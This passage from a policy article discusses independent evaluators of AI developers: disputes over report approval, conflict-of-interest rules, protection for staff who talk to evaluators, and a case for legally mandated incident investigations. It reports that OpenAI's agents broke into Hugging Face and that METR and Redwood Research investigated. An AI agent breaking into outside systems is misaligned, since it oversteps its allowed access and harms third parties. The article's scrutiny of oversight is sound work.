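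Both companies disputed at least part of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over whole reports and redacted only confidential information. It also said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

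The companies have good reason to worry that an evaluator who has seen one developer's training methods could reveal them to another. But the information that shows whether a model is dangerous can also be a trade secret. Anthropic's policy on new firms is harder to defend, because it puts the tightest control on the organisations that could expand a very small field. Reuters also reported discussion of barring embedded evaluators from working at two companies at once. Under that rule, ten developers that each admitted a team of six would need 60 different evaluators.

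Employees who talk to evaluators also need protection, because embedded evaluators rely on staff to answer their questions. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

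When METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and they changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they praised the access they eventually got.

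The evaluators also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. Even evaluators with editorial control may choose to hold back. They would have less reason to do so if the law required developers to admit investigators after a serious incident, whether or not the developers had liked the previous report.
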